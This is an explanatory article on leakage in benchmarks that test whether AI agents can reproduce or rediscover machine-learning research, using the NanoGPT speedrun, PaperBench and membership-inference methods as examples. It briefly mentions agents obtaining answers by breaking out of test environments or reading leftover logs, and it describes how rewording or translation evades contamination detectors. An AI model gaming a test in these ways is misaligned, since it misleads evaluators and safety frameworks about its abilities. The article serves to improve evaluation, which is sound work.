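# Training-data leakage in tests of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning research

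## What these tests ask, and how a published answer confuses them

A common way to test whether AI can do machine-learning research is to give it research that people have already done. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run code and act over many steps, receives a published paper, a program or only a goal, and must reproduce the result or find it again. AI companies and outside evaluators use the scores to judge how much research such agents could do without people. But language models learn from public text and code, which may well include the paper, code and experiment logs for the result being tested. An agent with internet access may also find them during the test. A success can then reflect memory, research skill or both. Researchers call this problem leakage, or contamination.

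Suppose an agent receives a script that trains a small language model and is asked to make training faster. The agent replaces the script's optimiser (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights) with one that has been publicly available on GitHub for a year, and this cuts the training time by a third.

Anyone can confirm that the new script is faster by running it. The agent edited the code without breaking it and chose a method that suits this script, when many others would not have helped. But the faster script is no evidence that the agent would have found the method if nobody had published it. The agent may have recited the code from memory, known the technique by name and judged that it would fit, looked it up overnight, or worked it out. The script and the timing would be the same in every case. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*,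 compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other with prior access to the answer key.

A large experiment from August 2026 had a result much like that of the invented case. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models, 153 runs in all, on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. This version counts training steps, and the agents had no internet access. The best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reduced the count from 3,290 steps to 2,726, against a claimed human record of 2,600. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled ones already in the literature. The agents could not look these techniques up without internet access, but they could still remember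 them from training.

Almost every model came upon the same ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the wide gap between the models to how they ran experiments: the stronger ones repeated borderline results and went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. The score therefore still measured a real research ability, though a different one from invention. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes earlier runs in which the agents could read the contest's public submissions. They beat the human record at the time, 2,990 steps, with 2,930. When the instructions required every idea to pass a novelty check, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

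Borrowing alone doesn't count against an agent, because people also win speedruns by borrowing. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records of the main speedrun, nearly all of them set by people. Techniques imported directly from papers or libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold gain out of the total 31-fold speedup, and ideas invented in the contest accounted for a 1.6-fold gain. Borrowing becomes a problem when someone treats a score as evidence of invention, but the score doesn't distinguish invented ideas from imported ones.

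### Terms

An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the program around the model that lets it run code, search, keep notes and try again. The target result is the published improvement, method or finding that the agent has to reproduce or rediscover. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data, although later training stages may use newer material. Exposure means that the model's training data included the target result or material that reveals it.

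Leakage means that information about the target result reaches the agent by a route other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues likewise count prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score other than through the claimed capability. Any test of research skill presupposes background knowledge, such as an agent might gain from reading a thousand papers on optimisers. Whether one of those papers counts as leakage depends on what the tester wants to claim. Information can leak through training, or during the run itself through the web or files left within the agent's reach. Leakage during the run is called run-time leakage, and it can happen whatever the agent's knowledge cutoff.

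Exposure to a source paper may not raise a model's score by much. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design algorithms for large optimisation problems, checked which source papers each model seemed to remember. Claude Fable 5 showed signs of remembering 103 of them, or 57.2%. Excluding the tasks built on those papers lowered its solution-quality score from 0.60 to 0.57 and its feasibility score from 0.69 to 0.67, but raised a third measure from 0.39 to 0.42. The comparison is rough because the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the excluded ones, but it is a reason not to treat familiarity with a paper as proof of an inflated result.

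### Four kinds of test

The simplest kind of test gives the agent a paper's code to rerun. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) drew 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent gets each paper's code and data and answers questions about the output, such as a neural network's test accuracy after its tenth pass through the data. At the hardest level, its only guidance is a file of instructions, and it must install the necessary software and find the right command itself. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times beforehand, and they accept an answer if it falls within the range predicted from those runs. Their best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks in 2024. *Insights* records that the benchmark's maintainers announced in December 2025 that it was solved. According to the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, much of the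 improvement came from putting Claude Opus 4.5 into a different scaffold, and some from corrected grading.

Re-implementing a described method requires more of the agent. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and requires it to write the whole codebase from scratch, without access to the authors' code. A fresh machine then runs the submission, and a language model grades it against a checklist written with one of the paper's authors. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 requirements in total. This is a replication task, because the agent knows the target result and has to write code that achieves it.

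*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) tests a task that falls between rerunning a paper's code and rewriting it. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, gives the agent a paper, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper's code with some functions blanked out. The agent has to report the numbers from its own run, so Kim and colleagues delete all numerical results from the paper. An answer passes if it is within 5% of what the original code produces. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing.

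Kim and colleagues also tested an agent without the paper. With one function missing, the agent, built on GPT-4o, passed 34.1% of tasks without the paper and 35.3% with it, so the written description can hardly have been the source of the missing code. They found that the agent could often infer a function from the rest of the codebase. Memory of the public repository would produce the same result when only one function is missing. Memory fits less well with the result for four missing functions, where the agent without the paper failed completely, because a model that had memorized the repository should not have needed the paper.

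In a rediscovery task the agent gets only the starting point and the goal, and must find an improvement comparable to the target result. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 such tasks from successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent starts from one record's training script and tries to match the time saving of the next. Its score is the fraction of speedup recovered (FSR):

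FSR = (old record's time − agent's time) ÷ (old record's time − new record's time)

If people cut the training time from ten minutes to eight, and the agent starts from the ten-minute script and cuts it to nine, its FSR is 0.5. An agent that beats the human record scores above 1, and one that makes the script slower scores below 0. The formula counts any speedup, so an agent can score well with an idea that differs from the human one.

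The last kind of test is open optimisation, where the agent has a starting program and a number to improve but no particular published result to match. One example is RE-Bench, which Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Autonomous Research Agents* as measuring research engineering against human experts under equal time budgets. Even without a published result to match, agents still draw on the literature. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analyses 252 solutions that agents produced on tasks of improving AI systems, the best of three for each pairing of model and task. Most combined established techniques, and after manual review only three (1.2%) still counted as novel.

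| Kind of test | What the agent receives | What counts as the answer | What would leak it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning given code (CORE-Bench) | The authors' code and data | The values that the code outputs | Those values, from the paper or a log |
| Re-implementing a described method (PaperBench, AutoExperiment) | The paper, sometimes with part of the code | Working code that yields the reported results | The authors' code or someone else's version of it |
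| Rediscovering an improvement (speedrun tasks without hints) | The earlier script and the goal | The idea behind the improvement, and code that makes it work | Any description of the improvement |
| Open optimisation (RE-Bench) | A starting program and a number to improve | Any solution that scores well | A strong solution to the same task |

A description of the method is therefore a legitimate input to a replication task but a leak in a rediscovery task. In the speedrunning benchmark, Zhao and colleagues ran agents on the same 19 targets with and without hints about the next record. The hints were pseudocode, a plain-language description, a short mock paper, or a combination of these. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. Pseudocode alone took agents built on OpenAI's o3-mini to about 40%, and all three hints together took them to 46% in the best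 scaffold. Today's models are far stronger, so these percentages are out of date, but the gap shows how much a page of text can help an agent. If that page leaks into a test meant to measure rediscovery, the test becomes easier and measures something else.

An agent can have the answer and still fail to implement it. Agents built on DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that attempts at the more complex changes led to buggy code. A leak might have done little to raise the score of a model like this.

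### Why research tests suffer more than exams

An examiner who fears that the questions have leaked can write new ones and keep them private. This works much less well for research tests, because their targets are public before anyone builds the test. Angulo and colleagues use the term "derivative contamination" for cases where the benchmark itself never leaked but its source material is in the training data. Their example is a private set of questions written from published medical case reports, which a model can answer correctly by recalling the reports. A replication or rediscovery task has the same problem, however carefully its builder hides the checklist. Ding and colleagues list both hidden checks and the use of papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff among the features of the strongest replication benchmarks.

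Testers make leakage worse because they tend to choose prominent or already replicated work, which other people are more likely to have written about. Starace and colleagues took papers that ICML had selected for Spotlight or Oral presentation. Kim and colleagues wanted papers they could be sure were replicable, so they picked ones that outside teams had already replicated in a public challenge, with well-documented repositories. This is a sensible way to ensure quality, but it also means that the original paper is not the only account of the method in circulation. Successful methods continue to attract new accounts. Muon, an optimiser invented in the NanoGPT speedrun, has since been used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and each adoption gives people another reason to write about it.

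METR distinguishes direct contamination, through public codebases, from indirect contamination, through the published literature. Starting the agent from the contest's latest record reduces direct contamination, since no later record exists to copy. Indirect contamination is harder to rule out because the idea that would produce the next record may already be in a paper about something else. Much of the human progress came from such papers.

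### Why evaluators use known results anyway

An unsolved problem would avoid most of this but give the evaluator little to measure against. A published result comes with a human baseline. People have worked on the speedrun for more than two years, and METR proposes to start agents at a chosen point in its history and compare their progress with the human effort from that point. Starace and colleagues hired machine-learning PhDs to attempt three of the papers in their test. The best of three attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Evaluators also know that a published result is attainable, so they can attribute a failure to the agent rather than to the problem.

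The other attraction is an objective score. Calculating FSR requires the next record's time, and scoring CORE-Bench requires the output of a successful run. Without such reference results, experts would have to judge each piece of work on its merits, which is slow. Even with a checklist, an expert can take tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt by hand. But Ding and colleagues point out that an accuracy of 0.91 is correct only for a particular data split, random seed, data preparation and metric definition, and that a faulty re-implementation may pass if its result happens to be close to the published figure.

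A further reason, from Siegel and colleagues, is that an agent must be able to reproduce existing work before it can be trusted with new work. On that view, a replication score is useful even if it doesn't measure originality. An agent that reproduces old results well will not necessarily make discoveries, though a high score tempts people to infer that it will.

Companies now attach consequences to such scores. Starace and colleagues offered PaperBench as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out the model abilities that require stronger precautions. OpenAI reported a shortened NanoGPT speedrun in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Prime Intellect notes that Anthropic has an internal test in which the agent optimises a model on a single machine without graphics processors. If memory has raised a score, the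 automation of AI research looks closer than it is. A company that wrongly attributes a real gain to memory may leave out precautions that its own framework requires.

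## Finding out where the target result has been published

Before running a test on a published result, the tester has to find out where the answer is already available, in what form and since when. People describe a successful method in code, logs, announcements and later papers, so looking up one paper isn't enough. Any one of these sources may give an agent enough information to reproduce the result. The NanoGPT speedrun is a useful example because nearly everything about it is public and several tests of AI agents take their targets from it.

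### The NanoGPT speedrun and its public trail

Contestants train a small GPT-2 model with 124 million active parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They train it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. A run counts if the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls to 3.28 on text kept out of training. BlinkDL, in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, copied the rules as they stood in November 2024. Under those rules, contestants may not change how the script handles the data, apart from the batch size, but they may change almost anything else.

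The first script, from May 2024, took 45 minutes, and nearly 100 later records cut that to 39.9 seconds. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a run of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the first. Brunborg's script uses the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table of which tokens (word fragments) follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This step shortened the run by 83.2%, compared with 81.4% for all the other records since January 2025 combined.

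Jordan keeps a numbered history of the records in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's GitHub repository. In the November 2024 version, each entry has a time, a date, a short title such as "Untied embed and lm_head", and a link to a post on X or another announcement. Most entries also link to a training log, and some of these logs contain the complete program. Jordan told readers who wanted the code for the then-newest record to take it from its log. A tester who deletes the next record's script but leaves the log folder in place therefore leaves the answer where the agent can read it.

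Each record also has a pull request or commit on GitHub, which shows the code changes line by line. METR went through all of these and found that they often cite the paper or post behind the idea. Contestants have also explained the changes elsewhere. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a forum post, ranks 16 changes by importance, estimates how many seconds each one saves and lists the pull request numbers. Brunborg's page has a one-line description of every record since January 2025, with the times before and after.

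Lists like these help an agent even when they include no code. METR points out that the public history contains only the ideas that worked, while contestants may have tried many that failed. An agent that remembers the list can skip much of the contestants' trial and error.

Copies of this material exist beyond the original repository. Open-source catalogues and a mirror of GitHub under another domain name reproduce Jordan's README. BlinkDL's version of the project trains a different kind of network but includes the contest's history up to 10 November 2024 and the code for Muon. Other projects have also adopted the methods. The contest started from Andrej Karpathy's GPT-2 trainer, and Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that many recent improvements to nanochat, his own training project, came from the speedrun repository. A model could therefore learn these methods from nanochat without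 having seen the contest.

Evaluators also publish material that could reveal how to reach the target result. Zhao and colleagues published the code of their speedrunning benchmark and printed examples of its hints in an appendix. Prime Intellect released its agents' scratchpads and about 10,000 run logs. *Aster* (2026), a paper about an AI system for scientific discovery, describes how the system cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by making the code use memory better and avoid repeated calculations. This material is useful to other researchers, but it may end up in the training data of the next models tested.

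Anyone searching this material should identify records by description and date, because sources number them differently. BlinkDL's copy skips number 10, so METR's eleventh record is number 12 there. Published times also vary. Brunborg lists record 21 at 176, 179.8 and 180.8 seconds, depending on the timing method and software version.

### One record up close

Muon, the optimiser introduced in record 3, shows how many forms a single answer can take. The record dates from 4 October 2024 and cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. For each weight matrix, Muon combines recent gradients, which indicate how the loss responds to small changes in each weight, into a matrix G, from which it computes the update to the weights. Like any matrix, G can be written as

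G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V hold a set of directions and S holds the strength of each one. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ. This keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so that a few dominant directions no longer determine most of the update.

Computing U and V exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead scales G down to a matrix X and applies the following update five times:

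X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315

The strengths then settle between about 0.68 and 1.13, which Jordan found close enough to 1 in practice.

Searching for Muon's formula is more useful than searching for its name. Someone may have put Muon into another program under a different label, but anyone who copied the original code also copied the formula's three coefficients. A tester can search for those coefficients and for "Newton-Schulz", the name of this kind of iteration. These searches will still miss descriptions in plain language. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on the test. Filters that look for matching word sequences would not have caught the reworded questions.

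The search also has to cover work from before the record. In the README, Jordan traces the use of the iteration to a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, which suggested it for computing part of an older optimiser called Shampoo. Other details came from Jordan's earlier speedruns on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. So training data that ended just before October 2024 may include the record's most important ingredient, even though it can't include the record itself.

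### Five types of leakage

Angulo and colleagues sort leakage into five types according to which safeguards it gets past. Four happen in training. In direct leakage, the model has seen the test item itself, while in derivative leakage it has seen only the item's source material. In temporal leakage, the model has learned of an outcome that was still unknown at the time in which the question is set. In distributional leakage, the item is new, but the model has seen so many similar ones that it can answer from the pattern. The fifth type, acquired leakage, happens at run time and includes answers that an agent gets by breaking out of the test environment.

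The table applies the types to a rediscovery task in which the agent gets the script of record 2 and should find an improvement comparable to Muon.

| Type | How Muon could reach the agent | Safeguard that fails | Safeguard that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model trained on the benchmark's own Muon task, for example on its hints | None of those below is aimed at it | Keeping the benchmark private and removing copies from training data |
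| Derivative | The model trained on Jordan's repository or the post on X | Keeping the benchmark private | Checking which sources were public; tasks that require combining several sources |
| Temporal | The model learned from later reports that Muon works well for large models | Checking the sources behind the task | Questions still open at the knowledge cutoff |
| Distributional | The model has seen or practised so many speedruns that it knows which changes usually pay | Using a record set after the knowledge cutoff | Changing the task in ways that leave the required skill the same, and comparing scores |
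| Acquired | The agent finds the code in a log folder or on the web | Every safeguard that concerns training data | Clean files, no network access, and a review of what the agent did |

Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative leakage by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. This would not have worked for Muon, because the method had been public since October 2024, months before Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark around it. The most complete copy of the answer therefore counts as derivative leakage.

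METR and Angulo and colleagues define direct leakage differently. Jordan's repository is a public codebase, so METR would count it as a source of direct leakage, but under the rule of Angulo and colleagues it is a source of derivative leakage. A tester who reports only that "direct leakage was excluded" could mean either definition, so it is safer to name the excluded files.

Temporal leakage can occur even if the model has never seen a speedrun script. A current model probably knows that Kimi K2's developers trained it with Muon. If the model has to speed up a script that uses AdamW, the usual optimiser, it can go straight to Muon. In October 2024 nobody knew this, and Jordan had to show by experiment that Muon was better.

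Distributional leakage is the hardest type to distinguish from skill. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) includes an example prompt with an existing speedrun script, its result, and a request for one change that improves both the time and the loss. A model trained on many tasks like this may do well on a record it has never seen, either because it has become better at research or only because it has become better at speedruns. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of altered versions of the task before the test, all requiring the same ability, and reporting the scores on the original and altered versions side by side. A difference is evidence of distributional leakage only if it is larger than chance would produce, and even then it is not proof.

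For a speedrun, the tester could change the text dataset, the model size or the target loss, but the agent may already know the altered version. For example, the prompt in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* replaces the H100 processors with older A100s and gives credit for lowering the loss below 3.28.

Acquired leakage depends on the run, so a benchmark's builder cannot rule it out in advance for every user. For the other types, a search can show that the answer was public, but usually not that a given model trained on it, because companies rarely let outsiders search their training data. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an entry in their proposed reporting form, and for a closed model it will often be the only accurate entry.

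### A benchmark made from the records

Zhao and colleagues built their 19 speedrunning tasks from the first 21 records in this public history. That gave them 20 steps from one record to the next, and they dropped one that only upgraded PyTorch, the software library behind the scripts. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

On the Muon task, with the times in the contest's history, an agent that brings the script from 31.4 minutes to 28.8 recovers this fraction of the speedup:

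FSR = (31.4 − 28.8) ÷ (31.4 − 24.9) = 2.6 ÷ 6.5 = 0.4

Zhao and colleagues reran the human records on their own machines so that hardware differences would not distort the comparison, and averaged the FSR over all 19 tasks. This average gives small and large improvements equal weight. For example, one record in November 2024 reduced the time from 7.8 minutes to 7.23. An agent would score 0.4 on that step by saving about 14 seconds, but would have to save 156 seconds to get the same score on the Muon step.

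Averaging can also hide leakage. An agent that had memorised three of the 19 records perfectly and scored zero on the others would average about 0.16. The low averages without hints, at most 0.20, therefore don't rule out memorisation on particular tasks, and a tester who suspects it should check the score for each record.

The experiment used four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) in five scaffolds, with six combinations of hints and three repetitions, for 6,840 runs in all. The results depended heavily on the form of the hint. Agents built on o3-mini reached about 40% of the human speedup with pseudocode, but only 16% to 26% with the plain-language description, depending on the scaffold, and 12% to 25% with the mock paper. The 46% that they reached with all three hints came from a single scaffold. In the simplest scaffold, which makes separate attempts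 and keeps the best, adding the other two hints to the pseudocode lowered the score from 40% to 24%.

At least for o3-mini, leaked pseudocode would have helped more than a leaked paper. Today's models can probably turn a prose description into working code much more reliably than those tested in 2025, so a tester should not dismiss a source just because it contains no code.

Zhao and colleagues also measured whether the agents had made the same changes as the human contestants. They used a model that converts each script into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar programs lie close together. The measure is

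similarity = 1 − (distance from agent's script to new record) ÷ (distance from old record to new record)

If the old and new records are 10 units apart and the agent's script ends up 6 units from the new one, the similarity is 0.4. An agent that changes nothing scores 0. For a second measure, DeepSeek-R1 estimated the fraction of the human changes that each agent had reproduced. On both measures, agents whose code was closer to the human solution tended to recover more of the speedup. The correlation was modest for the embeddings, though stronger when the hints were more detailed.

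The measure was meant to check whether agents had reproduced the intended change, but it could also help detect leakage. If an agent without hints produces a script very close to the next record, the tester has reason to look further. The similarity would not prove leakage, because some improvements can be written in only a few ways. In the runs without hints, DeepSeek-R1 often left the script unchanged, whereas reciting the next record would have changed it.

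One experiment tested whether agents had failed because they lacked information. Record 12 got its speedup from FlexAttention, a part of PyTorch that lets programmers write efficient variants of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to others in the text. METR puts the speedup at 30% and describes the contestant's work as essentially a switch to the new library. FlexAttention came out in August 2024, possibly after the knowledge cutoffs of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and both models did badly on this task. Zhao and colleagues therefore added the blog post that introduced FlexAttention, including its code examples, to the prompt. The scores fell from 0.09 to 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini.

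Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble using knowledge that wasn't in their training data. Prompt length is another possible explanation for o3-mini, which often did worse when it received several hints together. That fits DeepSeek-R1 less well, because combined hints usually helped it. Either way, having a relevant document in the prompt did not mean that the agent could use it. Testers can use a list of public sources to identify what could have leaked, but they need to measure the effect on the score separately.

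In another test, an agent built on o3-mini received all the hints but had to build each record on its own previous script. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second (the Muon step), and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it had recovered about 60% of the Muon speedup. So even a full description of the answer helped this agent much less when it had to build on its own code.

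Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that many of the records may have been public before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. They argue that neither DeepSeek-R1 nor o3-mini reproduced the human speedups accurately, and that separating memory from generalisation will matter more once models approach the top of the scale. Models have now reached that point. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that the best run of August 2026 in the step-counting version of the contest closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting script and the human record. The tasks differ too much to compare this number with the FSR scores, but performance is no longer low enough to suggest that memory played a small part.

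### How much of the progress came from the literature

Searching the repository and its copies covers only the places where someone describes the record itself, not the earlier papers that contestants drew on. An analyst at METR, with help from the coding agent Claude Code, went through the code changes for the 77 records set by March 2026 and labelled where each main idea came from, which gives a sense of how much contestants borrowed.

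An idea counts as imported if the contestant applied a technique directly from a paper or library, such as the FlashAttention 3 library in record 29. It counts as adapted if the contestant significantly modified existing work. In record 11, for instance, the contestant added to a language model a pattern of connections between layers from the U-net, a network designed for images. An idea counts as invented if it originated in the contest, as Muon did.

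Adapted ideas made training 3.0 times faster. Multiplying this by the factors for imported ideas (6.7) and invented ones (1.6) gives the total speedup of 31 times, apart from rounding. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide up the progress is on a logarithmic scale, where imported ideas account for a little over half and invented ones for about a seventh. METR also rated how difficult the ideas were. Those it considered shallow or moderate, such as upgrading a library or adjusting a known technique with some expertise, together gave a speedup of about 21 times. An agent that knew the literature well would therefore have had most of what the contest needed, even if it had never read the winning scripts.

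Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the records from January 2025 to March 2026 were inventions. A tester who wants a target with few precursors in the literature will therefore find more of them among the later records. The later gains are small, though, which makes them easier to confuse with ordinary variation between runs. Muon shortened training by 21%, while Paired Head Attention, which METR considers an invention with no clear precedent, shortened it by 3.1% according to Brunborg's list.

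The label "invented" also doesn't guarantee that the literature contained no clues. Muon has that label, although it relies on an iteration that Bernstein and Newhouse had proposed for a similar purpose. So does Bigram Hash Embedding, which combines a technique from 2017 with ideas from DeepSeek's Engram method. Someone else might have labeled either of them "adapted". The conclusion that borrowed ideas accounted for most of the progress would still hold if a few labels changed, but a tester who picks a single record as a target should read its sources rather than rely on the label.

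METR's remedy for leakage through public codebases is to start the agent from the newest record. This leaves no next record from which to calculate an FSR, so the task becomes open optimisation until a person beats the starting time. The protection is also temporary, since a model trained a few months later may have the next record in its training data.

Starting an agent from the newest record does little to prevent leakage from the literature, and the starting script can also contain clues to the next idea. The 39.9-second record that Brunborg improved on already used a table with 84.6 million rows for short token sequences. An agent that went from there to Brunborg's lookup table of hints would have had a strong clue, though it would not have copied a record. The human contestants had the same clue, so the comparison with them remains fair, but a claim that the agent came up with the approach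 on its own would be harder to defend.

For an older target, the most practical way to search the literature is to start from the pull request. The tester can read the papers it cites, then the papers those cite, and note when each part of the idea first became public. For FlashAttention 3, the search is short because the library's documentation contains the whole idea. For Muon, the search leads to several sources that each contain part of the idea, and the tester has to decide which of them an agent may know without undermining the claim the test is meant to support.

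## Checking whether the model remembers the target result

A model may not have learned a public answer, because developers discard much of the text they collect and the model retains only part of the rest. A recall probe checks directly whether the model has learned the answer, using questions or measurements separate from the task.

The choice of probe depends on access to the model and its training data. A developer can search the training data, and someone running an open model can see the probability of every token, but most users of commercial models can only ask questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, compares detection methods by the access they need and finds that no single method covers all types of contamination. Researchers designed most of these methods for exam questions or copyright disputes, where the concern is a particular text. In a research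 test, an agent can also benefit from an idea it absorbed from many texts, even if it couldn't recite any of them.

### Searching the training data

With the training data at hand, the simplest check is to look for copies. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the overlap is

overlap = (n-grams of the target text that also occur in the training data) ÷ (all n-grams of the target text)

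Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied a rule of this kind to 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They had no access to the models' training data, so they searched the web for the start of each question and checked the top five results. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its 8-grams appeared in the results and the correct answer appeared there word for word. A 50-word question has 43 8-grams, so at least 13 had to match. The rule flagged 13.8% of the questions. Without the overlap condition, it would have flagged 25.3%.

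A little rewording defeats this method. A sentence of 12 words contains five 8-grams, and all five include the fifth to eighth words, so replacing any one of those four words lowers the overlap from 100% to zero. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), a language model rewrites a test item repeatedly until the detector no longer flags it. Translating the item into another language also evades detection, and models trained on the translations still score much higher. *DVD* (2026) trained models of several sizes only on variants of test items, with no exact duplicates. Their scores rose significantly, and widely used detection methods failed to detect the contamination.

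The detector can miss a leaked research result even when nobody is trying to evade it, because each new account of a method like Muon rewords it. The detector can also raise false alarms, because consecutive speedrun scripts share most of their code. A training set that contained only record 2 would overlap heavily with record 3, so a tester should compare only the lines that record 3 added. A match on those lines is strong evidence of a copy, but a low overlap is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the idea.

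### Token probabilities and Min-K% Prob

Someone who can run the model, or whose interface returns token probabilities, can do without the training data. Deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data is called membership inference. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Min-K% Prob. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer such surprises. The method therefore ignores the easy tokens and averages over the K% with the lowest probability:

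Min-K% Prob(x) = (1 ÷ E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum includes only those least likely tokens, E is the number of those tokens, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Shi and colleagues found that K = 20 worked best. A score closer to zero means the text is more likely to have been in the training data.

Take the line of code that sets Muon's coefficients, and suppose that it has ten tokens. With K = 20, only the two least likely tokens count, and these will probably be digits. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the score is

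(ln 0.02 + ln 0.05) ÷ 2 = (−3.91 − 3.00) ÷ 2 = −3.45

A model that has memorised the line might give its two least likely tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50, for a score of −0.80. A tester using a threshold of −2 would classify the line as unseen in the first case and seen in the second.

The method doesn't specify what threshold to use when deciding whether a text was in the training data. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, call this an overlooked problem and report that most membership inference methods don't beat simple baselines by a statistically significant margin. Min-K% Prob also tends to misclassify unseen text made up of common words as training data, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024).

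Researchers usually report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Shi and colleagues averaged 0.72 on Wikipedia articles, using old articles as the seen texts and articles about events after 2022 as the unseen ones. Detection improved with longer texts and larger models.

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed that much of this success came from the seen articles being older than the unseen ones. They used the Pythia models, whose training data, a collection called the Pile, is public and has an official held-out portion. When the seen and unseen Wikipedia texts came from the same period, the AUC of Min-K% Prob fell to about 0.5. On papers from the preprint server arXiv it was near 0.4, so the method tended to rank unseen papers above seen ones. When they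 replaced the old articles with held-out text, so that neither group had been in the training data, the AUC was again 0.7 because the method was distinguishing old text from new text.

*SoK* (2024) found the same flaw in six datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership methods. A classifier that only counted words, without using any language model, could often tell the supposedly seen texts from the unseen ones.

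A tester could easily repeat this mistake with the speedrun by comparing records from 2024 with records set after the model's knowledge cutoff. The later scripts use newer techniques and library functions, so the model would predict them less accurately even if it had been trained on none of the scripts. A fair comparison requires unseen text of the same age and kind. Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts by the same author. A benchmark builder who works with a paper's authors might be able to get such drafts.

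Better methods have helped only somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models for comparison, which takes much more computation. This worked better than chance, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs for Min-K% Prob of 0.56 to 0.62 on original text, depending on its length, and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrases. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations: a model is usually trained on each text only once, among a vast number of others, and texts outside the training data share so many phrases with those in it that the two are hard to tell apart.

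Developers train today's agents heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and can make leakage harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on half the questions of several benchmarks and then tried to detect which half. Min-K% Prob and two similar measures reached an AUC of about 0.73 before reinforcement learning, but were close to chance after 156 steps of it. The model had become more confident about unseen questions too, which removed the difference that the detectors relied on. But it had not forgotten the questions it was trained on, since it still scored about 7 percentage points higher than a model with clean fine-tuning.

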